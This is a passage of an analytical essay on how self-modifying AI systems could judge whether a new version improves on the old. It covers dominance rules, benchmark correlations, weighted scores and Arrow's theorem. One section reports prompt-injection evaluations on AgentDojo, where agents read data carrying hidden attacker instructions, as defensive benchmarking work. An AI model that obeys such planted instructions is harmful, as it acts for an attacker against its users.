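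The way tasks are divided into types can by itself change whether a candidate counts as an improvement. Suppose a candidate gains 10 points at writing code and loses 6 at understanding images. If these are the only two task types and they count equally, its average rises by 2 points. If the image tasks are instead split into reading charts and recognising objects, and the candidate loses 6 points on each, its average across three equally weighted types falls by about 0.7 points. Both ways of dividing the tasks are reasonable, and the test results are the same.

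Model X would have a better claim than Model Y if one underlying capacity explained performance on all the tasks and Model X measured it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. Seeing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they find no clear reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving out vision would exclude a large part of human thinking, as would leaving out grasping objects, understanding speech or responding to emotions.

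Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject human abilities as the standard. People can do very little in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and they can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. AI systems have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence". Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, for example, but this doesn't show that they have the other abilities that may go with a high score in people.

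They concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Plausible measures therefore sometimes agree, and the argument doesn't rule out every ranking. They also concede that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Experiments are needed to find out how weak those correlations are.

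Chilson and Schwitzgebel also don't prove that a plausible Model Y always exists. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable reference machine can favour any computable policy, but admitted their machines were unnatural. The case for Model Y is strongest for pairs like P and A, where people with ordinary needs already disagree.

### How speed splits into many criteria

A pluralist can go further and argue that even a single criterion, such as speed, contains several. Insertion sort and quicksort, for example, are two ways to sort a list. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each one left past every larger item. Quicksort picks an item, separates the rest into smaller and larger ones, then sorts each group in the same way. The table shows roughly how many comparisons each method needs for 1,000 items, if quicksort picks its items at random.

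| Method | Nearly sorted list | Random list |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Quicksort | 13,000 | 13,000 |

A program that replaced insertion sort with quicksort would need about 19 times fewer comparisons on random lists and 13 times more on nearly sorted ones. On a mixture of the two, quicksort would need fewer on average unless more than about 95% of the lists were nearly sorted. Whether the rewrite makes the program faster therefore depends on the lists it will receive.

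MacFie (2016), in *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms*, proposes a score that makes these choices explicit. The score of an algorithm A is

$$S(A)=\sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\,r(\omega)\,D(c_A(\omega))$$

Here P(ω) is the probability of receiving input ω, r(ω) is the value of solving it, and c_A(ω) is the number of steps A takes. D is a discount factor that shrinks as the number of steps grows. MacFie leaves the choice of P, r and D to whoever applies the score. In software with buttons and menus, for instance, an answer quickly loses value if the user has to wait.

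One of MacFie's examples shows that an algorithm can be fast by one measure and slow by others. The algorithm takes n steps on every input of n bits except the one made entirely of zeros, on which it takes (n!)! steps, a number so large that both its worst-case and average times are terrible. But if inputs are random and 20 bits long, it finishes in 20 steps except about once in a million runs. An algorithm that always took 400 steps would have better worst-case and average times but would be slower on nearly every input. MacFie considers the first algorithm excellent.

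Sometimes the choice of inputs doesn't affect how two algorithms rank. MacFie analyses a version of mergesort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, that takes 9,976 comparisons on any list of 1,000 items. He shows that it never needs more comparisons than his version of quicksort, so it scores at least as well for every mixture of inputs and every discount rate. But mergesort usually needs more memory, so if memory also counts, it is no longer at least as good as quicksort on every criterion.

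### Problems with no fastest program

Even with a fixed definition of "faster", a problem may have no fastest program. In 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some problems have an endless series of faster and faster programs. His speedup theorem applies to any computable rule for how large each speedup must be, such as a rule that when the old program takes T steps, the new one takes at most log₂ T. For any such rule, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least the required amount.

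"Faster" here means faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The exceptions are unavoidable because no program can answer in less than one step. If a program takes a million steps on some input, the required speedups would cut this to 19 steps, then 4, then 2, then 1, and could go no further. Every input must therefore be an exception somewhere in the series. For someone who cares only about inputs up to a certain length, no endless series of programs can keep getting faster on all of them.

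The theorem does not apply to every problem. For example, sorting a random list of 1,000 items by comparing pairs takes at least about 8,530 comparisons on average, so repeated speedups of this kind are impossible for such methods. The theorem also does not give a system a way to find the faster program.

Blum's result rules out a scale that measures every program by how close it comes to the fastest possible one. It doesn't show that two programs can't be compared, so on its own it is weak support for pluralism.

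### Accepting only changes that dominate

Pluralism also suggests an acceptance rule under which a change counts as an improvement only if the candidate dominates the current version. Otherwise, the gains and losses are reported separately. The rule needs a list of criteria but no weights.

Among the four versions of the programming system, B replaces P under the rule because B solves as many tasks in half the time. The other candidates are then compared with B.

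| Candidate | Tasks solved, compared with B | Time per task, compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points more | 130 seconds slower |
| C | 5 points fewer | 30 seconds faster |

Neither A nor C dominates B, so the system keeps B and reports these figures. A user with hard problems can still choose A, and a user in a hurry can choose C.

The rule prevents losses from building up. If B dominates P and a later version dominates B, the later version also dominates P. After a thousand accepted changes, the system is still at least as good as the original on every listed criterion. A system that accepted a gain on any one criterion could return to a version it had already replaced, by replacing P with A for accuracy, A with C for speed, and C with P for accuracy again.

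A disadvantage is that the result depends on the starting point. A system that began as A would reject B, because B solves fewer tasks, and would stay at A. A system that began as P would end at B, and the rule gives no way to tell which of them had done better.

The list of criteria may also change. Aishwaryaprajna, Bellman and Landauer (2024), in *The Idea of Optimization for Self-Improving Systems*, observe that living things always have several goals and must keep adapting as those goals shift. They suggest that designers of self-improving computer systems might learn from this when deciding what improvement means. Under the dominance rule, a system would have to recheck its past decisions whenever the list changed.

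The rule also becomes very demanding as the list grows. Suppose there are k criteria, and a random change is equally likely to raise or lower each one, independently of the others. The probability that it raises them all is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If a change is equally likely to raise or lower each criterion, independently of the others, the chance that it raises all of them is 1 in 4 for two criteria, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about one in a million for twenty. A change that lowers every criterion is just as rare, so with ten criteria about 99.8% of changes would be neither better nor worse overall.

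A change is more likely to dominate when ties are allowed, so that no criterion may fall but only one has to rise. If each criterion is equally likely to rise, fall or stay the same, the chance that a change dominates is about 1 in 58 for ten criteria and 1 in 3,300 for twenty. The true odds are probably better, because real edits often affect only a few criteria and programmers don't choose them at random. But with a separate criterion for every computable environment, every policy is Pareto optimal, so a rule that accepts only dominating changes would reject every change in behaviour.

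### Whether abilities rise and fall together

The calculation assumed independent criteria, and critics of pluralism can reply that abilities are correlated. If changes in the scores on k criteria follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all k scores rise is 1 in k + 1. For ten criteria, that is 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 1,024. With even stronger correlations, one scale would capture most of what matters, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about lost information would be weak.

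Scores on AI benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and still 0.68 when the two come from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch uses this pattern to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a single number can capture. It finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that accounts for the most variation between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to a public leaderboard from July 2026, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores and analysed groups of models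 that all had scores on the same tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied it to models released up to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method.

| Study | Models or settings | Benchmarks | Variation captured by one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |
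| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

For comparison, Krakauer gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for tests of human abilities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that a model's scores on five benchmarks were enough to predict its other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. This is strong evidence that the abilities of present AI systems are related.

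But the share of variation that one factor explains depends on the data and method. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimated missing scores in a broader set of benchmarks and found that the first component captured only about half the variation. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier analysis of 29 language models found three factors, and the largest explained 33% of the variation that the tests shared.

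Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child more words doesn't increase their height. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that a related measure, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks had in common, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to be sure that there was any real drop.

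The scores also have some structure beyond the first component. Epoch AI found a weaker second component on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models were good at tasks that involve many actions, but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos' data, the second component separated coding and long documents from web research and competition mathematics. Zhu found that three factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than an average of the other scores did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. This was true for linear prediction methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

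Krakauer argues that AI abilities are becoming more varied. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second group has only four models, too few to establish a trend. He also found that removing the first component from five benchmarks left scores with an average correlation of −0.24. Most of this negative correlation comes from the calculation itself rather than from hidden trade-offs between abilities. Removing a nearly equally weighted average from five scores makes the remainders sum to almost zero, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

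### Why correlated scores do not settle the matter

For a self-modifying system, the important question is how a change that improves one ability affects the others. Correlations between finished models don't show this. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the first principal component of benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

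In the deep world, a change that raised one score would usually raise the others, so a single scale would be a good guide to improvement. In the contingent world, a system that edited itself to code better might gain nothing in mathematics. Epoch considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

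Tests of individual changes would be more informative. The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer experiments come close to such tests. Its gains carried over well from SWE-bench to Polyglot but only weakly in the other direction, although both benchmarks test programming.

A single scale may also be too coarse to judge small changes. An error of 3.9 points is acceptable for predicting roughly where a new model will score. But Darzi and colleagues' searches gained only four to eight points in total, so a prediction with that error couldn't show whether one edit had raised or lowered the score by a point.

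Benchmarks also cover only some of the relevant qualities. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) notes that analysing scores can't reveal abilities that the benchmarks don't test, or that hardly vary among the models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch's own warning that specialised models may get low index values "despite being very capable within their domain". The scores in these studies mostly measure how well a model does its tasks, not how much time or memory it uses. Even a perfect scale of ability would not determine whether A's extra ten points are worth another 80 seconds.

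### Changes that nearly everyone would accept

A second reply to the pluralist is that refusing all trade-offs is unreasonable. Suppose P solves 60% of tasks and takes 100 seconds per task, while a candidate solves 90% and takes 101 seconds. Almost any user would switch, but the dominance rule rejects the candidate because it is one second slower. With a long list of criteria, the rule would reject many such changes.

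Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. So they also have reason to dislike strict dominance, under which one new mistake would be enough to reject a candidate that had improved everywhere else, if that kind of task had its own criterion.

The pluralist can answer that rejecting a candidate automatically is different from calling it worse. The system can report that the candidate scores 30 points higher and takes one second longer, and a person can then approve the change. This is a good answer when someone is available to read the report, but a system that rewrites itself hundreds of times without supervision would need a rule for these cases in advance.

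A rule could ignore small losses, such as anything under 1%, but these would add up over many changes. If each of a hundred accepted changes made the system just under 1% slower, it would take about 2.7 times as long per task. Measuring losses against the original version instead of the latest one would prevent this, although someone would still have to choose the limit.

The concession about chess programs suggests a better rule. People don't dominate a chess program, because it beats them at chess, but they still rank as more general on almost every plausible measure. Similarly, a system could accept a candidate whenever it came out ahead under every plausible weighting of the criteria. This rule would accept the candidate that solves 90% of tasks, but it still wouldn't settle the comparison between A and P. Using it requires deciding which weightings are plausible, but not choosing one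 of them. Combining conflicting rankings into one would go further, but it faces limits such as Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory.

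## Whether conflicting criteria can be combined without an arbitrary choice

People usually object to a weighted score because the weights decide the result and nobody has a good reason to prefer one set of weights to another. The four versions of the programming system show how much the result depends on the weights and on the choice of units, which is easier to overlook.

### Weights and units in the worked example

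Accuracy, the share of tasks solved, already runs from 0 to 1. Speed needs a similar scale, so let it be 1 minus the seconds per task divided by 200. An instant answer then scores 1, and an answer that takes 200 seconds scores 0. If w is the weight on accuracy, each version's score is

$$J = w \cdot \text{accuracy} + (1-w)\left(1-\frac{\text{seconds}}{200}\right)$$

| Version | Accuracy | Speed | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.85 | Score at w = 0.95 |
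|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.595 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.610 | 0.670 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.603 | 0.568 |

A beats P only if w is above 0.8, and C beats P only if w is below about 0.89. Between those values, both are improvements on P, although one is slower than P and the other is less accurate. C has the highest score when w is below 0.75, B when w is between 0.75 and about 0.87, and A when w is higher. P never has the highest score because B dominates it.

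Dividing the seconds by 400 instead of 200, with w still at 0.75, raises P's score from 0.575 to 0.638 and A's from 0.550 to 0.663. A, which scored worse than P before, now counts as an improvement, although the weights and test results are the same.

The weight and the divisor matter only through the exchange rate they imply between accuracy and time. If the divisor is M, one percentage point of accuracy is worth

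$$\frac{M}{100}\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}\ \text{seconds.}$$

At w = 0.75, a point is worth 6 seconds with a divisor of 200 and 12 seconds with a divisor of 400. A gains ten points over P and takes 80 seconds longer, so it beats P whenever a point is worth more than 8 seconds. C loses five points and saves 80 seconds, so it beats P whenever a point is worth less than 16 seconds.

The effect of equal weights depends on the divisor, so they aren't a neutral choice. With w = 0.5, a point is worth 2 seconds if the divisor is 200 and 10 seconds if it is 1,000, so A loses to P with one divisor and beats it with the other.

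Rescaling each criterion so that the worst version scores 0 and the best scores 1 also avoids choosing a divisor. With equal weights, C then beats P by 0.50 to 0.42. But suppose the system writes a fifth version, which solves 55% of tasks and takes 340 seconds. This version is useless because all four others dominate it, yet adding it stretches the time scale, and P now beats C by 0.54 to 0.50.

A weighted score can also exclude a reasonable compromise. A candidate that solved 58% of tasks in 40 seconds would be Pareto optimal, because B is slower and C is less accurate. It would beat B only if a percentage point were worth less than 5 seconds, and C only if one were worth more than about 6.7 seconds, so no weight would make it the best version.

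### Thresholds, priorities and discounts

Some rules need no weights. For example, a system can reject every version that falls below a threshold on one criterion, then pick the best of the rest on another. If the system requires a version to solve at least 58% of tasks and then chooses the fastest, it picks B. It would pick C with a threshold of 50% and A with a threshold of 65%.

This rule assumes that no gain in speed can make up for a score just below the threshold, and that extra accuracy above it has no value. Those assumptions are reasonable when value drops suddenly, as with a deadline after which an answer is useless, but poor when value declines gradually. The threshold also lets chance affect which versions pass. A version with a true success rate of 55% would still reach the 58% threshold on a 200-task test about one time in five.

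Strict priority ranks versions by one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. With accuracy first, the order is A, B, P, C, and with speed first it is C, B, P, A. Putting accuracy first means that no gain in speed can outweigh even the smallest loss of accuracy, so a candidate that solved one more task in a thousand but took a day over each would replace the current version.

The natural repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can lead a self-modifying system back to a version it has already replaced. Suppose that speed decides between versions whose accuracy differs by less than 3 percentage points, and that three versions solve 64%, 62% and 60% of tasks in 90, 60 and 30 seconds. The system would replace the first with the second, and the second with the third, because each replacement is faster. It would then replace the third with the first, which is 4 points more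 accurate.

In its exponential form, MacFie's discounted score halves the value of a correct answer after each fixed period, called the half-life. If each version takes its average time on every task, A beats P when the half-life is longer than about 6 minutes, and C beats P when it is shorter than about 10.6 minutes. The score counts a wrong answer as zero, however long it takes, and so ignores any harm the answer does.

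The half-life has a clearer meaning than a weight, because someone can ask users how soon an answer stops being useful. But the ranking also depends on the machine's speed. On a machine twice as fast, A would beat P with any half-life above about 3 minutes.

MacFie also describes a self-improving theorem prover that uses a discounted score. The prover searches for proofs that some program scores above a target, and it keeps raising the target. If some program provably scores above a level s, the scores of the programs the prover finds approach or pass s. A replacement can still score lower than the program before it, because the proof shows only that the replacement beats the target. The guarantee holds for one discount rate and one mixture of problems.

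### The weights in the Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, put a weighted score inside a working system. In each round, the best version so far studies the archive of earlier versions and edits the code to make the next one. "Best" means the highest utility, where s is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c the cost per problem in dollars and t the time in seconds:

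$$U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

The system stops any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves that attempt's utility. Below the limits, a dollar counts as much as 30 seconds or 5 percentage points of score. A point is therefore worth 6 seconds, the same rate as in the worked example with w = 0.75 and a divisor of 200. If the four versions cost the same to run, this formula would reject A and accept B and C.

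Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% in version 14, then slipped to 51% in version 15. Version 15 also beat the first agent on the other three benchmarks in the run. Average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70, and average time fell from 130.2 seconds to 114.5. Because version 15 was better than the first agent on all of these measures, calling it an improvement doesn't depend on the weights.

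The weights do matter for choosing among the later versions. Averaged over the four benchmarks, version 14 scored 2.75 points higher than version 12, but it cost 62 cents more per problem and took 13 seconds longer. By a rough calculation that counts the benchmarks equally and ignores the timeout penalty, version 12 has the higher utility. Doubling both limits, to $20 and 600 seconds, would make version 14's utility slightly higher.

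Adding the terms also rewards an agent for failing quickly and at low cost. An agent that immediately returned an empty answer for free would have a utility of 0.5, almost the same as one that solved every task but needed $10 and nearly 300 seconds for each. A discounted score avoids this because it multiplies success by speed, so a program that solves nothing scores zero.

The criteria in the formula also affect one another. Robeyns and colleagues point out that the five-minute limit probably lowered the first agent's scores, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. With a longer limit, the first agent might have scored well above 17%, and the same edits would have looked more like gains in speed than in accuracy.

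### Postponing the choice in MOAE

In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid fixing the criteria's weights before the search. For each user request, their system, Multi-Objective Agent Evolution, rewrites a short set of instructions about planning, using tools, checking results and stopping, but leaves the agent's code and language model unchanged. It judges each run by three criteria: how well the agent does the task, how disciplined and well supported its steps are (the "trajectory"), and its risk of obeying hostile text in the data it reads.

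The search has two stages:

1. It runs the original instructions once, then makes two rounds of changes. Each round produces one new set of instructions aimed at each criterion, which makes seven runs in all. An archive keeps every run that no other run dominates.
2. It removes any run with a lower task score or a higher safety risk than the original. From the rest, it picks the best trajectory, using safety and then the task score to break ties.

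The final rule therefore combines thresholds with strict priority. The table shows average results on 180 trip-planning requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark, with Google's Gemma model as the agent.

| Method | Task | Trajectory | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 |
| Best of seven runs of the original | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.280 |
| Weighted search, equal weights | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 |
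| Weighted search, half the weight on the task | 0.814 | 0.968 | 0.236 |
| Weighted search, half the weight on safety | 0.742 | 0.958 | 0.142 |
| MOAE, final rule | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 |
| MOAE, highest task score | 0.871 | 0.983 | 0.247 |
| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.913 | 0.063 |

With two other models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the task score rose by 0.092 and 0.095 and the risk fell by 0.133 and 0.096.

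The comparison with the original instructions is biased toward the method, because the final rule discards any run that scores worse on the task or on safety. Picking the best of seven unmodified runs is a fairer comparison. MOAE beat it on all three criteria with Gemma and DeepSeek, but with Qwen3 it had a higher risk, 0.400 against 0.369. Jiang and colleagues also scored the runs with a separate evaluator that had given no feedback during the search. By its scores, the runs still improved on the original by 0.088 on the task and 0.010 on trajectory, and risk fell by 0.087.

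They also tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the data an agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker.

| Model and setting | Gain in tasks completed | 95% interval | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, attacks through tool knowledge | 7.8 points | 1.6 to 15.6 | 0% before and after |
| Gemma, direct injection | 3.2 points | 0 to 8.1 | 4.8% before, 0% after |
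| Qwen3, official attacks | 12.5 points | 4.7 to 20.3 | 9.4% before, 0% after |

The intervals are wide because each setting has only about 64 attacked cases. With no successes in 64 attempts, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 5%.

With Gemma, only 13.9% of requests produced a run that beat the original on all three criteria. But dominance allows ties, and the final rule replaced the original for 101 of the 180 requests, always with a run that measured no worse on any criterion. It kept the original for the other 79, where no run dominated it. The search used about seven times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single run, and token use was not one of the three criteria.

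The criteria themselves also contain weights. The trajectory score gives 30% to valid tool use, 30% to looking up the necessary information, 25% to supporting evidence and 15% to avoiding waste. These particular weights made little difference, since 91.7% of the final selections stayed the same under other weights. Jiang and colleagues call the order of priorities "an application choice" and accept that their method postpones this choice without eliminating it. Postponing it is still useful, because a user who cares most about safety can pick a different run from the same search.

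*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a related system that trains a model on its own corrected failures. The system first applies minimum thresholds for usefulness, for not refusing harmless requests and for valid tool use. It then keeps the corrections that no other correction dominates, and ranks them by a weighted score minus a penalty for the largest weighted shortfall. With Qwen3-8B, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 81.2% to 54.0%, and the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 13.2% to 39.2%. The system's designers had to choose the thresholds, the weights and the size of the penalty.

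### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

Each of these rules has an awkward feature, and a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 explains why a better rule is hard to find. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to benchmarks by treating each criterion as a voter and each AI model as a candidate. The versions of a self-modifying system can be treated as candidates in the same way.

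A rule combines the rankings that the criteria give into one overall ranking. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Its overall ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If every criterion ranks one version above another, so does the rule.
- The rule's verdict on two versions depends only on how each criterion ranks those two. This condition is called independence.

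Arrow proved that with at least three versions and a finite number of criteria, any rule that meets all four conditions makes one criterion a dictator, meaning that whenever that criterion ranks one version above another, the overall ranking does too.

The argument is short when accuracy and speed are the only criteria. Suppose version A is more accurate than version P, P is faster, and a rule puts A above P. Let Q be a version that is both slower and less accurate than P. Both criteria put P above Q, so the rule does too, and consistency requires it to put A above Q. This holds whether A or Q is faster, so by independence the rule must put A above Q whenever A is more accurate. Similar steps with other groups of three versions extend this to every pair, which makes accuracy the dictator. If the rule had put P above A, speed would have become the dictator. The full proof also rules out a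 tie.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds that the theorem can be read as describing dictatorship, since only dictatorial rules meet the last two conditions. Strict priority is one such rule, and to meet all four conditions it cannot trade any accuracy for speed.

Rules without a dictator break one of the conditions. Majority voting breaks consistency, as Gordienko and colleagues show with three language models on a logic exam.

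| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three criteria, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A system that switched whenever a candidate did better on most criteria could cycle through these three models forever. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

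Averaging the ranks avoids cycles but breaks independence. On a history exam, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5, but the order reversed when the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the other models. Additions of this kind reversed rankings in 44 of the 57 subjects. Adding the useless candidate in the worked example also reversed the order of P and C.

The first condition is the easiest to give up, because real criteria don't produce every possible combination of rankings. If versions lie along a line from quick and rough to slow and careful, each criterion may favor one point on the line and rank versions lower the further they are from it in either direction. When an odd number of criteria have this structure, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and criteria and found that 1,426 of them (41%) had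 this structure in all 57 subjects.

This avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it has limits for self-modification. A new version may not fit on the line, so a system would have to check the structure again after every change. Majority voting also gives each criterion one vote, so the choice of criteria acts as a hidden set of weights. For example, splitting speed into average time and worst-case time would give speed two votes instead of one.

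### Environments as voters

Arrow's theorem applies only when the number of voters is finite. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, relies on this limit to compare systems across infinitely many environments, as Legg and Hutter wanted to do, but without their weights. He treats each environment as a voter that favors whichever of two systems earns more total reward in it, or ranks them equally if they earn the same. Both the systems and the environments are deterministic.

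With finitely many environments, unanimity and independence would make one environment a dictator, meaning that it decides every comparison. Alexander proves that no single environment can do this, because for any system and any environment, another system earns the same reward there by blindly replaying the same list of actions. Testing in that environment alone could not distinguish the two.

With infinitely many environments, rules without a dictator exist. Each one corresponds to an ultrafilter, which is a way of deciding which sets of environments are large enough to win a vote:

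- The empty set loses.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The environments that two winning sets share form a winning set.
- For every set, either that set or the set of all other environments wins.

The condition about shared environments keeps the ranking consistent. If A beats B in one winning set and B beats C in another, then A beats C wherever the two sets overlap, and that overlap is also a winning set. An ultrafilter is "free" if no single environment forms a winning set, so no environment is a dictator.

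Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can give an explicit example. If the environments are numbered, either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered ones must count as decisive. An ultrafilter has to settle infinitely many questions like this consistently, and no procedure that anyone could write down settles them all.

Even if someone had such a rule, test results alone could never decide a comparison. Every real test suite is finite, and under a free ultrafilter, differences in finitely many environments don't affect the ranking. A candidate that did better in a million environments and equally well in all the others would only tie with the current version.

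A weaker form of dictatorship also remains. *Fair Ordering in Replicated Systems via Streaming Social Choice* (2023) notes that Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, whose 1972 theorem Alexander relies on, still found "dictatorial sets" of voters. When all the environments in a winning set agree, they decide the result regardless of the others. Any winning set of a free ultrafilter can be split into two parts, one of which is still a winning set, so the deciding group can be made smaller indefinitely.

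Different ultrafilters can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, much as different reference machines can in Legg and Hutter's measure, and Alexander doesn't claim to have found the one correct ranking. He argues that a definition that depends on arbitrary choices should leave them open as a parameter instead of building them in. This makes the choice visible, but anyone who wants a ranking must still pick an ultrafilter.

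Alexander adds a caveat that also applies to Arrow's theorem. The theorem assumes that a voter's ranking in one election places no limit on its ranking in another, but the votes of environments are not independent. If two systems act identically in some environment, that environment must give them the same reward and vote the same way on both. Other rules without a dictator might therefore exist, although he expects them to be hard to find. Criteria such as running time and cost are linked too. Arrow's theorem shows that no perfect rule works for every conceivable set of rankings, but it leaves open whether one exists for the rankings that real versions produce.

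### Whether the sizes of differences help

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, which treat a gain of ten points and a gain of a tenth of a point alike. A defender of weighted scores can reply that tests measure the size of each difference. If the rule can use those sizes, a weighted score satisfies unanimity, gives a consistent ranking and has no dictator. If the scales are fixed, the way it ranks two versions also doesn't depend on the scores of other versions.

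Alexander gives a reason for ignoring the size of rewards. Any environment has a counterpart that is identical except that every reward is multiplied by 10,000, so the size of a reward means nothing by itself. This argument is convincing for abstract rewards but much less so for seconds, dollars and solved tasks, which have fixed meanings.

The sizes of differences must be comparable between criteria as well as meaningful within each one. We can measure with a stopwatch that A takes 80 seconds longer than P, but not how many points of accuracy those 80 seconds are worth. For some criteria, differences have no meaningful size. Gordienko and colleagues give interpretability as an example. Reviewers may agree that one program is easier to understand than another without being able to say by how much.

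Multiplying scores instead of adding them removes part of the problem. If a version's score is its accuracy divided by its time, switching from seconds to minutes changes every score by the same factor and preserves the ranking, so neither measure has to be rescaled first. But accuracy and time need not count equally, and their relative importance still has to be chosen, now with an exponent instead of a weight. If the score is accuracy raised to the power k and divided by time, A beats P when k is above about 3.8, and C beats P when k is below about 18.5.

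So the defender is right that using sizes avoids Arrow's theorem, but this requires an exchange rate between the criteria, which test results alone do not provide.

### Whether a purpose or a price can fix the weights

The system's purpose can set the exchange rate between accuracy and computing time, so that nobody has to pick a weight. Suppose a company earns $5 for each solved task and pays half a cent for each second of computing. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth 5 cents per task, or 10 seconds. The average profit per task is $2.50 with P, $2.60 with A, $2.75 with B and $2.65 with C. All three candidates therefore improve on P, and B is the best.

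A purpose can also determine the exponent on accuracy. Suppose a job consists of four tasks and pays only if all four succeed, and the system must restart from the beginning if any of them fails. The chance of success is then the accuracy raised to the fourth power. If the system discovers a failure only at the end, A completes about 1.20 jobs an hour and P about 1.17. This reverses their ranking on single tasks, where P solves about 22 an hour and A about 14.

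Prices also make it possible to check weights that someone has already chosen. The weights in the Self-Improving Coding Agent imply that a solved problem is worth $20 and an hour of waiting costs $120. These figures are a claim about a user, and a company that knows how much a solved problem and an hour of its engineers' time are worth can judge whether the claim is right for it.

A choice is arbitrary if it affects the verdict and nothing about the situation supports it over the alternatives. A choice is purpose-relative if it follows from what the system is for, so that anyone with the same purpose would have reason to make it. Dividing by 200 instead of 400 while keeping the same weight is arbitrary. Valuing a point at 10 seconds because of what customers pay is purpose-relative. A different company would use a different rate, but both companies would have a reason for their choice.

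The purpose doesn't have to give an exact rate. A beats P for anyone who values a point at more than 8 seconds, so a company that knows only that its rate is between 10 and 15 seconds can still accept A. It can also accept C, because its rate is below 16 seconds. Only the choice between A and B would remain open, because it depends on whether the rate is above or below 13 seconds.

A purpose therefore removes the arbitrary choice only if it is specific enough, as it is for a system with one job and known prices. Even then, the ranking of versions may change later even if the code doesn't. If the price of computing halved, the company's rate would rise to 20 seconds per point, making A the best version and C worse than P.

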